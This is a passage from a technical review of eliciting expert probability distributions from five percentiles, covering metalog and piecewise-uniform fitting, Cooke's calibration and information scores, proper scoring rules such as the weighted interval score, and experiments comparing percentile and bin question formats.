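A quantile function must never fall, because a higher percentile cannot have a lower value. The five equations do not guarantee this. Suppose an expert gives 0, 47, 50, 53 and 100. These answers are in increasing order. They are also symmetrical, so *a*₃ and *a*₅ are zero, while *a*₂ is 46.1 and *a*₄ is −190.7. The slope of the quantile function at the median is 4*a*₂ + *a*₄, or about −6, so the function falls there, putting the 45th percentile at 50.3 and the 55th at 49.7.

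The expert has put half the probability into a range six units wide and left long tails on both sides, and a five-term metalog cannot bend sharply enough to fit those answers. When answers are symmetrical, the 90% range must be between 1.8 and about 11.6 times as wide as the 50% range, and here it is nearly 17 times as wide. When answers are lopsided, like the engineer's, the analyst has to check the slope along the whole curve. The engineer's metalog passes this check.

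Real answers often fail that test at the other extreme, when the distribution is almost flat. The coefficient *a*₂ is then close to zero, and a slight asymmetry is enough to make the quantile function decrease in one tail. For example, the answers 10, 28, 50, 70 and 92 look unremarkable, but their metalog puts the 0.1th percentile at 11.4, above the stated 5th percentile of 10.

Rongen and colleagues tried to fit metalogs to expert answers from 49 studies that used the classical model, 17 of which asked for five percentiles. They report that "many" of the five-percentile answers could not be fitted, partly because so many experts gave nearly flat distributions, but they give no figure. When a fit failed, they split the answers at the median and fitted one three-term metalog to the lower three percentiles and another to the upper three. This leaves a jump in the density at the median. Three-term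 metalogs can't fit every answer either. If the 5th percentile is 10 and the 95th is 90, the median must lie between 20 and 80 unless the analyst adds a bound.

Rongen and colleagues recommend the piecewise-uniform distribution as the standard choice in the classical model because it makes few assumptions and is easy to apply. They would allow a metalog where a calculation needs a smooth curve. When they hid the quartiles from both methods, neither recovered them well, so a smoother curve is not necessarily closer to what the expert believes.

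### What the five numbers leave open

The agreement between the three means might suggest that the five percentiles determine the mean, but they don't. Suppose the limits of 8 and 152 are right. The mean is lowest if all the probability in each interval sits at the bottom of the interval:

0.05 × 8 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.20 × 75 + 0.05 × 140 = 47.65

If it is all at the top, the mean is 74.85. A manufacturer who expects to pay for each fault could therefore budget for 48 faults per million pumps or for 75 without contradicting any of the engineer's answers. These extremes are unrealistic, but they show how much the mean depends on the assumed shape.

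With only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the mean could be anywhere from about 39 to 94. Adding the quartiles cuts the width of that range from 55 to 27. This is a clear benefit of asking for five percentiles, provided the expert's quartiles are real judgments.

The quartiles give no information about the top 5%, though. If the upper limit is 1,000 instead of 152, the highest possible mean with five percentiles is about 117. Raising the limit by another 100 units raises the highest possible mean by five, and without a limit the mean has no maximum.

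The choice of tail can also affect how far data can move the estimate. Suppose a million pumps run for a year and have 200 faults. If the true rate is λ faults per million pumps, the number of faults has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so the likelihood of seeing 200 is proportional to λ²⁰⁰*e*^(−λ), which is highest at λ = 200. But the piecewise-uniform prior gives no probability to rates above 152, so the posterior gives them none either. The posterior is concentrated just below 152, with a mean of about 149, and even a decade of similar data could not move it above 152.

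With the lognormal prior, the posterior mean is about 196, and the metalog gives nearly the same answer. Both priors gave low probability to rates near 200, but the data were strong enough to outweigh that. An upper limit that comes from a 10% rule rather than the physics of the pump is therefore dangerous in a prior. An analyst who wants a piecewise-uniform prior can ask the engineer for a limit that the rate cannot exceed.

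An analyst can also check for conflict between the prior and the data. *bayprior*, the 2026 package, divides the distance between the prior mean and the observed value by their combined spread. With the lognormal prior, whose standard deviation is 39.4, and a standard error of 14.1 for the count, the result is

(200 − 61.4)/√(39.4² + 14.1²) = 3.31

The package's check treats every prior as normal, whatever its shape. Under a normal prior, a result at least this far above the mean would have a probability of about 0.05%. Under the lognormal prior, the probability of 200 or more faults is about 1.1%, more than 20 times higher. The data are still surprising, but the check exaggerates the conflict because it ignores the long upper tail that the engineer described.

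### Answers that are only roughly right

An engineer who says there is a 25% chance of a rate below 35 might just as easily have said 23% or 27%. Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, shows how such small imprecision affects the choice of curve. Gosling supposes that an expert's beliefs follow a standard normal distribution and that the expert states the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Each percentile may be off by 2.5 percentage points, so the stated 25th could really be the 22.5th or the 27.5th, and the value given for each percentile may be off by 0.05.

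A normal curve fits these answers, but so do a *t* distribution with heavier tails and a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The 99th percentile is about 17 for a Cauchy curve within these tolerances and 2.3 for the normal curve. Gosling concludes that the analyst should test how sensitive the results are to the tails, especially if there are no data or the data are far from what the expert expected.

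The 5th and 95th percentiles would rule out extreme curves better than Gosling's 10th and 90th. With the same tolerances, no Cauchy curve can fit the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution unless the expert's "5%" is really nearly 10%. But Gosling expects imprecision to grow towards the tails, and O'Hagan doubts that people can distinguish small probabilities at all. The outer percentiles can therefore rule out the most extreme curves, but not milder differences in the tails. For example, a lognormal curve with a median of 50 has a 99th percentile of 264 if the engineer's 140 is really the 92.5th percentile, and 170 if it is really the 97.5th.

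Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that fitting a standard family forces the expert's beliefs into that family's shape and takes no account of other distributions that would fit the same answers. They instead treat the expert's density curve as an unknown that the analyst learns about through Bayes' rule.

*Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*, by Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues, describes the method step by step. The analyst begins with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which the heights at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The process is centred on a familiar shape, such as a normal density, and other settings control how smooth the curves are and how far they may stray from that shape. Each of the expert's answers then sets the area under part of the curve. For the engineer, the area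 to the left of 35 is 0.25. Because areas are sums of heights, they also have a normal distribution, so a standard formula can update the process to match the expert's answers. A computer then draws many curves from the updated process and discards any that dip below zero. The average of the remaining curves serves as the prior, and the spread between them shows how much the expert's answers left undecided.

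To allow for imprecise answers, Daneshkhah and colleagues assume that each stated probability equals the expert's true probability plus a small random error. When experts answer by placing counters in bins, the value of each counter gives a natural size for the error. With 20 counters, each is worth 5%, so rounding alone can shift a probability by up to 2.5 percentage points. Allowing for the error makes the analyst less certain about the expert's beliefs but doesn't change the beliefs themselves.

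The method is weakest in the tails, where there are few answers and the curves revert to the analyst's starting shape. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review, notes that the original version can understate the analyst's uncertainty there. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions* (Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, 2007) develops a version for priors with heavy tails that can also use the expert's judgment of the most likely value. No fitting method can replace answers the expert didn't give. For a single quantity, it may be enough to repeat the final analysis with two or three different curves and see whether the conclusion changes.

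Pitcan studies how imprecise judgments can be before they stop being worth using, but in a different method, where the expert gives example values and rates how plausible each one is. The analyst then fits the density curve to these ratings. For the families of curves that Pitcan studied, the ratings improved the estimate as long as their typical error was below about 60%. Above that, the analyst would do better to use only the example values. No comparable threshold is available for percentiles, where the expert's answers are the only data.

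### Several quantities at once

Most models have more than one unknown. Suppose the engineer also gives 20, 35, 50, 75 and 140 for a second type of pump. The analyst now has a distribution for each rate, but not a joint distribution for the two together. If the rates are independent, the chance that both exceed 140 is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If the same seal supplier causes most faults in both pumps, the two rates could rise and fall together, and the chance could be as high as 5%. The ten percentiles are the same in both cases. As Perepolkin and colleagues note, infinitely many joint distributions have the same individual distributions, so more percentiles for each quantity would not show how the quantities are related.

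The analyst therefore has to ask about the connection directly. For example, they could ask how likely the second rate is to be above its median if the first is above its own. An answer of 50% fits independence, and 100% means that both rates are always on the same side of their medians. Suppose the engineer answers 70%.

A Gaussian copula turns this answer into a joint distribution. The analyst replaces each rate with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so that 140 becomes 1.645 for either pump, and assumes that the two normal values have a joint normal distribution. The correlation that matches an answer of 70% is sin(π × (0.7 − 0.5)), or 0.59. The chance that both rates exceed 140 is then about 1.5%, six times what it would be if the rates were independent. The method doesn't change either pump's five percentiles. *SHELF* (Oakley, April 2026), the software package's documentation,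 lists Gaussian copulas among the package's tools for several quantities.

The copula is another assumption about shape, and it has the same weakness as the curves for a single quantity. The engineer's 70% describes what happens around the medians, so a different copula could match it and still give a probability other than 1.5% that both rates are very high. If the manufacturer's main worry is that both pumps fail often, the analyst should ask about that case as well.

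Some quantities depend on each other by definition. Graziadio and Wilson needed the probabilities that a patient would treat the symptoms at home, see a family doctor or go to hospital. These must add up to one, so their distributions cannot be chosen independently. The researchers gave a beta distribution to the probability of the first option, then another to the probability of the second option given that the patient had not chosen the first, and so on. This guarantees that every simulated set of probabilities adds up to one.

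### From predictions to parameters

*elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) uses the term "predictive elicitation" for asking an expert about observable outcomes instead of a model's parameters. The analyst must then fit a curve to the expert's percentiles and work out which priors for the parameters would produce such predictions.

Suppose the analyst asks how many faults a fleet of 100,000 pumps will have next year. The engineer's percentiles will then reflect year-to-year variation in the count as well as uncertainty about the rate. Under the lognormal prior, the expected count is 6.1. The unknown rate contributes 15.5 to the variance, and Poisson variation contributes 6.1, more than a quarter of the total. Dividing the engineer's percentiles by the fleet size and using them as percentiles of the rate would therefore make the prior too wide.

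With a Poisson count, the analyst can work out how much variation to remove, because the mean determines the variance. The analyst cannot do this with other models. Suppose an expert's predictions for a single measurement follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. Because variances add, the expert may be uncertain about the average with a standard deviation of 3 and expect individual measurements to vary around it with a standard deviation of 4, or the reverse. Both versions predict the same percentiles, so the analyst could not distinguish them by asking for more percentiles. The analyst needs to ask a different question, such as how much the expert would revise the prediction after seeing the average of a large sample.

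*elicito*, Bockting and Bürkner's Python package, searches for suitable priors by simulation. The analyst specifies the statistical model, the general form of the prior and the quantities that the expert will predict, such as the quartiles of the outcome for each group of patients. The program then goes through four steps:

1. It draws parameter values from a trial prior and simulates outcomes from them.
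2. It calculates the same percentiles from the simulated outcomes that the expert gave.
3. It adds up the differences between the two sets, with weights that the analyst can choose.
4. It adjusts the prior to reduce this total, and repeats the process until the total stops falling.

Bockting and Bürkner warn that the expert's answers usually do not single out one prior, so an analyst who runs the search only once could mistake the prior it finds for the expert's opinion. They advise running the search several times from different starting points and showing the resulting priors to the expert. If the expert finds some of them implausible, the analyst needs to ask for more information. If a prior shrinks almost to a single value during the search, the answers may contain too little information to guide the search.

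The package can also use a neural network to learn a joint prior for all the parameters without assuming a standard family, a technique the same researchers describe in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*. This flexibility makes it easier to match the expert's answers but also leaves more priors that match them equally well. An earlier predictive method, in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020), allows for imprecise answers and measures how well the chosen model can reproduce them. A poor match may mean that the model is wrong for the problem rather than that the expert's answers are wrong.

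Pitcan notes that researchers have tested recent automated methods, including Bockting and Bürkner's, on case studies, but have not proved how accurate the resulting priors are. A close match between simulated and stated percentiles shows that the search found a prior that fits the expert's percentiles, but not whether those percentiles were any good.

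## How calibration and informativeness are scored

In the classical model, every expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst can check against the truth. Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions whose answers will appear soon after the session, such as a figure in an official report due the following month, because no expert can look these up. More often, analysts have to use existing data that the experts are unlikely to have seen. Cooke then scores each expert separately for calibration and informativeness, whereas epidemic forecasters usually give each forecast a single score that reflects both.

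### The calibration score

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Five percentiles create six intervals, and the hypothesis is that true values fall into them independently with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05)

Suppose the engineer answers *N* calibration questions, and a share *s*ᵢ of the true values falls in interval *i*. Under the hypothesis, the likelihood of these results is a product with one factor of *p*ᵢ for each true value in interval *i*. Replacing each *p*ᵢ with the observed share *s*ᵢ gives the highest likelihood that any fixed set of probabilities could achieve. The logarithm of the second likelihood divided by the first is *N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), and Cooke's statistic is twice that:

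2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The statistic is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the hypothesis is true and there are many questions, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom (one fewer than the six shares, because they must add up to one). The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's statistic. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

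Suppose the engineer answers ten questions with these results:

| Interval | Expected true values | Observed true values | Contribution to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 2 | 5.545 |
| 5th to 25th | 2 | 1 | −1.386 |
| 25th to 50th | 2.5 | 2 | −0.893 |
| 50th to 75th | 2.5 | 2 | −0.893 |
| 75th to 95th | 2 | 1 | −1.386 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 2 | 5.545 |

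The contributions add up to 6.53, which gives a calibration score of about 0.26. This score is a p-value, meaning that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 26% of the time if the chi-square approximation is accurate. It is not the probability that the engineer is well calibrated. Cooke uses the p-value to measure how well an expert's probabilities agree with the facts, not to reject experts who score below a conventional significance level.

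The calculation treats every question as separate evidence. If several of the ten questions concerned pumps with the same type of seal, one wrong belief about the seal could cause several misses, and the engineer would score worse than the evidence justified.

### Why ten questions reveal so little

The engineer's 90% ranges missed the true value on four of ten questions. A well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time, so a score of 0.26 seems too high.

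The quartiles are partly responsible. If the analyst scores the same answers on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles alone, the counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, the statistic is 6.22 with three degrees of freedom, and the score falls to about 0.10. Adding the quartiles raises the statistic by only 0.31, because the six true values inside the 90% ranges are spread between the inner intervals much as they should be. But the average value of the statistic for a well-calibrated expert rises from about three to about five, so the excess of misses looks less unusual.

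Including the quartiles can also reveal errors that don't show up with three percentiles. Suppose another expert answers 20 questions, and the counts in the six intervals are 1, 8, 1, 1, 8 and 1. The 90% ranges contain 18 of the true values, as they should, but the 50% ranges contain two instead of ten. This expert's calibration score is a perfect 1 with three percentiles but about 0.008 with five.

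The number of questions affects the score even more. If the engineer had answered 20 questions with the same shares, the statistic would have doubled to 13.07 and the score would have been about 0.02. An analyst therefore can't directly compare scores from studies with different numbers of questions. Cooke's remedy is to use the smaller number in the formula for both studies, which would bring the engineer's score back to 0.26.

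Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real fault. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated severely overconfident experts who gave three percentiles and whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. Such an expert scored below 0.05 only 54% of the time on ten questions and 36% on five. The overconfident expert also outscored a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time on ten questions and 24% on five.

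With five percentiles and ten questions, the expected number of true values in each outer interval is only 0.5. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test requires an expected number of at least five in every interval, which would take 100 questions. Analysts often accept one, which would take 20. With ten questions, no expert can match the expected numbers exactly, because the actual counts are whole numbers. The highest possible score is about 0.96, for an expert with one true value in each outer interval, twice the expected number. An expert with none in either outer interval can score at most 0.82.

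The score also depends on which side of a percentile a true value falls, but not on how far away it is. Two true values fell above the engineer's 95th percentiles. If one of them had fallen just below, the engineer's score would have been 0.58 instead of 0.26. Cooke reports that removing a single question commonly changes an expert's score by a factor of three or more. Cooke argues for ten questions on practical grounds, because more would burden the experts and the differences between experts are usually large enough for a coarse test to detect.

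### The information score

The information score measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a background distribution that the analyst chooses, usually a flat one. If the background gives interval *i* a probability *g*ᵢ, the score for one question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ)

This formula compares the stated probabilities with the background, just as the calibration score compares the observed shares with the stated probabilities. The analyst averages the result over all questions. A score of zero means the expert's distribution is as flat as the background.

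The 10% rule described earlier sets the limits of the flat background. Suppose the engineer gives percentiles of 20, 35, 50, 75 and 140 for a calibration question, the true value is between 20 and 140, and no other expert answers. The background then runs from 8 to 152. The interval from 35 to 50 covers 10.4% of that width, but the engineer gave it 25% of the probability, so it contributes 0.25 × ln(2.4), or 0.22. The contributions from all six intervals add up to a score of 0.23.

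If a second engineer's answers run from 20 to 400, as in the earlier example, the background runs from −18 to 438 and the first engineer's score rises to 1.16. Information scores can therefore be compared only within a panel. The rule can also produce impossible values, such as a fault rate of −18. For quantities that experts think about in orders of magnitude, Cooke advises a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale, which avoids negative values.

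Halving an interval's width doubles *p*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ, which adds *p*ᵢ ln 2 to the information score. The four intervals between the 5th and 95th percentiles contain 90% of the probability, so halving them all adds about 0.9 × 0.69, or 0.62. Cooke says that doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, but this is true only if the score was about 0.6 to begin with. If the first engineer moved every percentile halfway towards the median while the second changed nothing, the first engineer's score would rise from 1.16 to 1.76, or by about half.

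The information score is designed to respond slowly as an expert's ranges narrow. Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. When the analyst multiplies the two to weight the experts, calibration dominates, so narrow ranges can't make up for very poor calibration. Because the information score has no units, the analyst can also average it over questions about metres, days and fault rates, which would not be possible with a standard deviation.

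### Scoring each answer with a proper rule

A scoring rule assigns a number to a single answer once the truth is known. The rule is proper if experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other answer has a worse expected score.

Pinball loss is a proper rule for one percentile, and lower is better. The loss is the distance between the truth and the stated percentile, multiplied by the percentile's probability if the truth is above it and by the remaining probability if the truth is below. For the engineer's 95th percentile of 140, a true rate of 160 gives a loss of 0.95 × 20, or 19, while a true rate of 120 gives 0.05 × 20, or 1. Raising the answer by one unit would reduce the loss by 0.95 if the truth is higher and increase it by 0.05 if the truth is lower. These changes balance on average when the engineer thinks the truth is 19 times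 as likely to be below the answer as above it, which is the case at the 95th percentile.

Unequal penalties like these arise naturally in decisions. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) derives the same rule from a cost *C* and a loss *L*, with the percentile's probability equal to 1 − *C*/*L*. For example, if a spare part costs 1 and each missing part costs 20, a manager should stock enough parts to cover the 95th percentile of demand.

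A related rule, the interval score, scores a whole range. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true value. For a 50% range, the multiplier is 4. The engineer's 90% range scores 120 if the true rate is 100, and 520 (120 + 20 × 20) if the true rate is 160.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) combines the interval scores with the error of the median into a weighted interval score. With the paper's standard weights, the score equals twice the average pinball loss over the percentiles. If the true rate is 100, the engineer's five losses are 4, 16.25, 25, 18.75 and 2, so the weighted interval score is 2 × 66/5, or 26.4. If the true rate is 160, the score is 70.4. *EpiFlow* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the score the de facto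 standard in epidemic forecasting.

With many evenly spaced percentiles, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS requires the expert's complete cumulative curve. It compares that curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value, and adds up the squared vertical gap between them over all possible values. For the engineer's piecewise-uniform distribution and a true rate of 100, the CRPS is 28.6, close to the weighted interval score of 26.4 from the five percentiles alone.

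These rules penalise a miss according to its size, whereas the calibration score only counts it. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital bed demand, with 95th percentiles of 118 and 128, when the true number is 190. The second forecast gets the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9. The first gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, because its tail is slightly heavier.

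Bracher and colleagues think that when a hospital is planning its beds, a score should take into account the distance between the forecast and the outcome. But they cite an argument that a rule that ignores this distance, such as the logarithmic score, may suit inference better. Analysts use priors for inference, but the logarithmic score requires a density, which five percentiles do not determine, so the score would depend partly on the curve the analyst chose.

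### Honest answers and good answers

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality". Suppose an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the standard scoring rules, each toss gets the same score whether it lands heads or tails, so 100 heads in a row produce the same total as 50 heads and 50 tails. Only a score for the whole set of answers can reveal the mismatch between the expert's probabilities and 100 heads in a row.

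In another of their examples, two forecasters each give rain a 5% chance on 100 days, a 15% chance on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly 5 days in the first group, 15 in the second, and so on up to 95. For the second, it rains on one day in each of the five groups with forecasts below 50%, and on 99 days in each of the five groups above 50%. The Brier score is a common proper scoring rule based on squared errors, and lower scores are better. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but scores 0.18, while the first scores 0.34.

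But the second forecaster is also more useful for many decisions. Someone who took an umbrella whenever the forecast was above 50% would be right on 99% of days with the second forecaster and on 75% with the first. Someone who took one whenever the forecast was above 40% would do worse with the second forecaster, because 99 of every 100 days with a 45% forecast stay dry. Cooke's objection is therefore strongest when the stated probabilities have to be taken at face value, as when an analyst turns them into a prior.

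Cooke (2022) makes a related criticism of the interval score in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. If the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an honest 90% range from 0.05 to 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who gives a zero-width range at 0.5 and claims it has a 40% chance of containing the truth gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.83. Cooke concedes that this strategy fails if the analyst requires 90% ranges, because the zero-width range then has an expected score of 5. The five-percentile format fixes the probabilities in advance, so the example does not apply to it.

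A weaker version of the objection does apply. Suppose an expert's real uncertainty is normal, but the expert states every percentile only half as far from the median as it should be. The 90% ranges will then contain the truth about 59% of the time. The expected interval score for the 90% range penalizes this overconfidence by rising 52%, but the expected weighted interval score over all five percentiles rises by only 12%. A well-calibrated expert whose real uncertainty is 12% greater would get the same expected weighted score. An analyst who saw only this score could not tell the two experts apart, although the overconfident expert's answers would make a much more dangerous prior.

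A proper scoring rule is meant to remove any reason for experts to misstate their beliefs. Bracher and colleagues recommend such rules for this reason, and the overconfident expert in the example would have scored better by giving the wider ranges. But the rule can't help experts who believe their narrow ranges are right, so in that case the analyst needs a separate measure of calibration. A weighted interval score is also in the units of the question. Measuring fault rates per billion pumps instead of per million would make the score a thousand times as large, and that question would dominate any total.

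### Five measures of calibration compared

Nane and Cooke remove the units by converting each true value into its percentile in the expert's fitted distribution. The CRPS then depends only on how far that percentile is from the 50th. The total over all questions has a known exact distribution for a well-calibrated expert, so the analyst can calculate a p-value without the chi-square approximation. But the total is the same whether all the true values fall at the 40th percentile or half fall at the 40th and half at the 60th. It is lowest, and the calibration score highest, when every true value equals the expert's median, however wide the ranges are. An expert could therefore gain by stating ranges that are too wide, so this version of the CRPS is not a proper rule.

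Rongen and colleagues compared it with Cooke's chi-square score and three other tests, which compare the percentiles of the true values with an even spread from 0 to 100. They simulated experts with different faults answering between 5 and 50 questions and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. In the table, location bias means consistently guessing too high or too low.

| Measure | What it compares | Overconfidence | Underconfidence | Location bias |
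|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | Number of true values in each interval | Sensitive | Sensitive | Fairly sensitive |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest gap from an even spread | Less sensitive | Less sensitive | Very sensitive |
| Cramér–von Mises | Total squared gap from an even spread | Less sensitive | Less sensitive | Very sensitive |
| Anderson–Darling | The same, with more weight on the tails | Sensitive | Sensitive | Very sensitive |
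| Scale-free CRPS | Distance of each true value from the median | Most sensitive | Gives better scores | Not sensitive |

On this evidence, the Anderson–Darling test looks better than chi-square. But like every measure in the table except chi-square, it needs a complete curve to work out where each true value falls, so the score depends on which curve is used. When Rongen and colleagues applied the test to 530 real experts, 46% scored above 0.05 with piecewise-uniform distributions but only 17% with metalogs. With chi-square, 27% scored above 0.05 in both cases.

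The gap comes mostly from the tails. The 10% rule stretches the piecewise-uniform limits, so a true value far outside an expert's range may count as only just beyond the 95th percentile. A metalog fitted to the expert's own answers places the same value much closer to the 100th percentile.

Rongen and colleagues advise against the scale-free CRPS and recommend chi-square as the default until further research shows whether Anderson–Darling has a real advantage. Cooke, who devised the chi-square score, is one of the paper's authors, but the simulations support the advice against the scale-free CRPS. The simulations are not evidence against the ordinary CRPS or the weighted interval score, which are proper rules and were not among the five measures.

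## Experiments comparing percentile questions with other formats

Researchers can use scores to compare question formats as well as experts. An analyst can give experts probabilities and ask for the matching values, as in the five-percentile format, or give them values and ask for probabilities. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that analysts often ask for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Some ask for many more, and a 2014 energy forecasting competition asked for every whole percentile.

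An analyst who fixes the values might give the pump engineer five bins, with edges at 25, 50, 75 and 100 faults per million. The engineer then divides 100% among the bins, without having to come up with any rates. If the engineer's beliefs match the five percentiles, with the probability spread evenly between them, the answers will be about 12%, 38%, 25%, 8% and 17%. Because the top bin has no upper edge, two engineers with 95th percentiles of 140 and 400 could give the same five answers.

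The bin edges also suggest to the expert which values are plausible, even if the analyst doesn't intend it. If the edges were at 100, 200, 300 and 400, the engineer would have to put 83% of the probability in the lowest bin, and might wonder whether a median of 50 was too low. In household surveys, the average inflation forecast changes with the midpoint and width of the bins.

### A direct test of the five percentiles

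Zhu and colleagues used their online surveys to compare the bin format with questions about exactly these five percentiles. The 1,147 respondents, aged 17 to 84, took part in seven surveys, five of which contained forecasting questions. The researchers divided the questions into five forms of six questions each. In the bin version of the ruble question described earlier, respondents divided 100% among five ranges: below 80, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or above.

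In the first forecasting survey, each respondent answered one form in percentiles and another in bins. In the last survey, they answered the same two forms with the formats swapped. Each person's two percentile scores therefore came from different questions, answered weeks apart. The correlation between these scores was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for the two bin scores.

The researchers also used Cronbach's alpha to measure how strongly people's scores on the six questions in a form correlated with each other. Alpha is near 0 if the scores are unrelated and near 1 if the questions all measure the same ability.

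| Form | Bins, first survey | Percentiles, first survey | Bins, last survey | Percentiles, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Percentiles had a higher alpha than bins on every form in both surveys, by 0.09 to 0.62. The average was 0.67 for percentiles and 0.36 for bins. A bin form would need about 21 questions to be as consistent as a percentile form with six, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test. Zhu and colleagues consider six percentile questions enough for acceptable reliability. This is a little generous, because a common rule of thumb is an alpha of at least 0.7, and only three of the ten percentile figures reach it.

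The researchers also used people's scores in the three middle surveys to predict their scores in the first and last. The middle scores explained 66% of the variation between people for percentiles and 17% for bins. With percentiles, accuracy in the first and last surveys fell steadily from the group that had done best in the middle surveys to the group that had done worst, so the result doesn't come only from a few very inaccurate respondents.

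### Why bins blur differences in skill

Part of the explanation is that bins limit the size of the measured error. Suppose the dollar closes at 92 rubles. One respondent was sure it would close at 96, and another, who didn't know the exchange rate, was sure it would close at 300. Both put 100% in the top bin, so they get the same score. In the percentile format, their answers miss by 4 and 208 rubles.

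Bins can also reward a bad forecaster for a lucky guess. If the dollar had jumped to 130 rubles, the respondent who was sure of 300 would have had a perfect bin score, because both values fall in the top bin, while a sensible forecaster who had put 10% there would have scored badly. The sensible forecaster's percentiles would still have been much closer to 130 than the respondent's.

Zhu and colleagues found both effects in simulations. When the outcome was close to what forecasters expected, the bin scores covered only a narrow range, so good and bad forecasters looked alike. When the outcome was far from what they expected, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities could get a perfect score. In the abstract of a later version, Zhu and colleagues report that it took fewer percentile questions than bin questions to recover the simulated forecasters' skill.

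Some of the real respondents did not understand the percentile questions, which may also have made the scores more consistent for a reason that has little to do with forecasting. Anyone who misreads the form in every survey will score badly in every survey, so the scores would partly measure whether people could follow the instructions. An analyst looking for good forecasters may not mind, but the effect would be much smaller among trained experts with an analyst beside them.

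### Consistent scores and calibrated ranges

Percentile questions better separated good forecasters from bad ones, but none of these results measures how often the true value fell inside the 90% ranges. If everyone had given ranges half as wide, the correlations might hardly have changed.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to specialists. An alpha of 0.67 means roughly that differences in skill account for two-thirds of the variance in scores, and luck for the rest. Pump engineers presumably differ less in their knowledge of pumps than members of the public do in their knowledge of the ruble. If the standard deviation of skill were half as large among the engineers, and the variance due to luck were the same, alpha would fall to about 0.33. The analyst would then need many more calibration questions to distinguish the engineers by skill.

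Several of the same researchers have since built a test of forecasting ability around percentile questions. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that the test takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. The test also measures abilities such as Bayesian reasoning, so this figure is not evidence for the percentile format alone. Two-thirds of "superforecasters", people whom earlier tournaments had identified as exceptionally accurate, scored above the 75th percentile, so an organisation that hired only from the top quarter would have turned away the other third. A commentary on an early version, *the forecasting proficiency test* in the newsletter Telling the Future, notes that the test identified the worst forecasters better than the best.

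Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, analysed percentile answers from 1,194 participants in the same project. They divided each answer's error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values to put fuel prices and percentages on the same scale. Their model estimates a typical error for each question and percentile, and scores each person's skill by how closely their errors cluster around the typical ones. On a question of average sensitivity, one extra point of skill reduces the scatter of a person's errors to about 37% of what it was.

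The skill score predicted accuracy on other questions well, and Setti and colleagues report that it was more precise than an ordinary accuracy score. But the highest possible skill score goes to a person who matches the model's expected answer at every percentile, and the model estimates those answers from the respondents' own. If nearly everyone's ranges were too narrow, someone who gave properly wide ranges would lose points. The method is suited to ranking people, but an analyst who needs a trustworthy prior still has to check the ranges against the true values.

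Some evidence suggests that accuracy on percentile questions reflects how people reason. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model check forecasters' written explanations for 60 patterns, such as the use of past frequencies. They developed the scoring on yes-or-no forecasts from a 2011–2015 tournament, then applied it to a newer study with percentile forecasts. The correlation between people's explanation scores and their accuracy was 0.46. Someone confused by the form may also write a confused explanation, so the correlation doesn't fully separate forecasting skill from skill at answering the questions.

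### Incoherent answers

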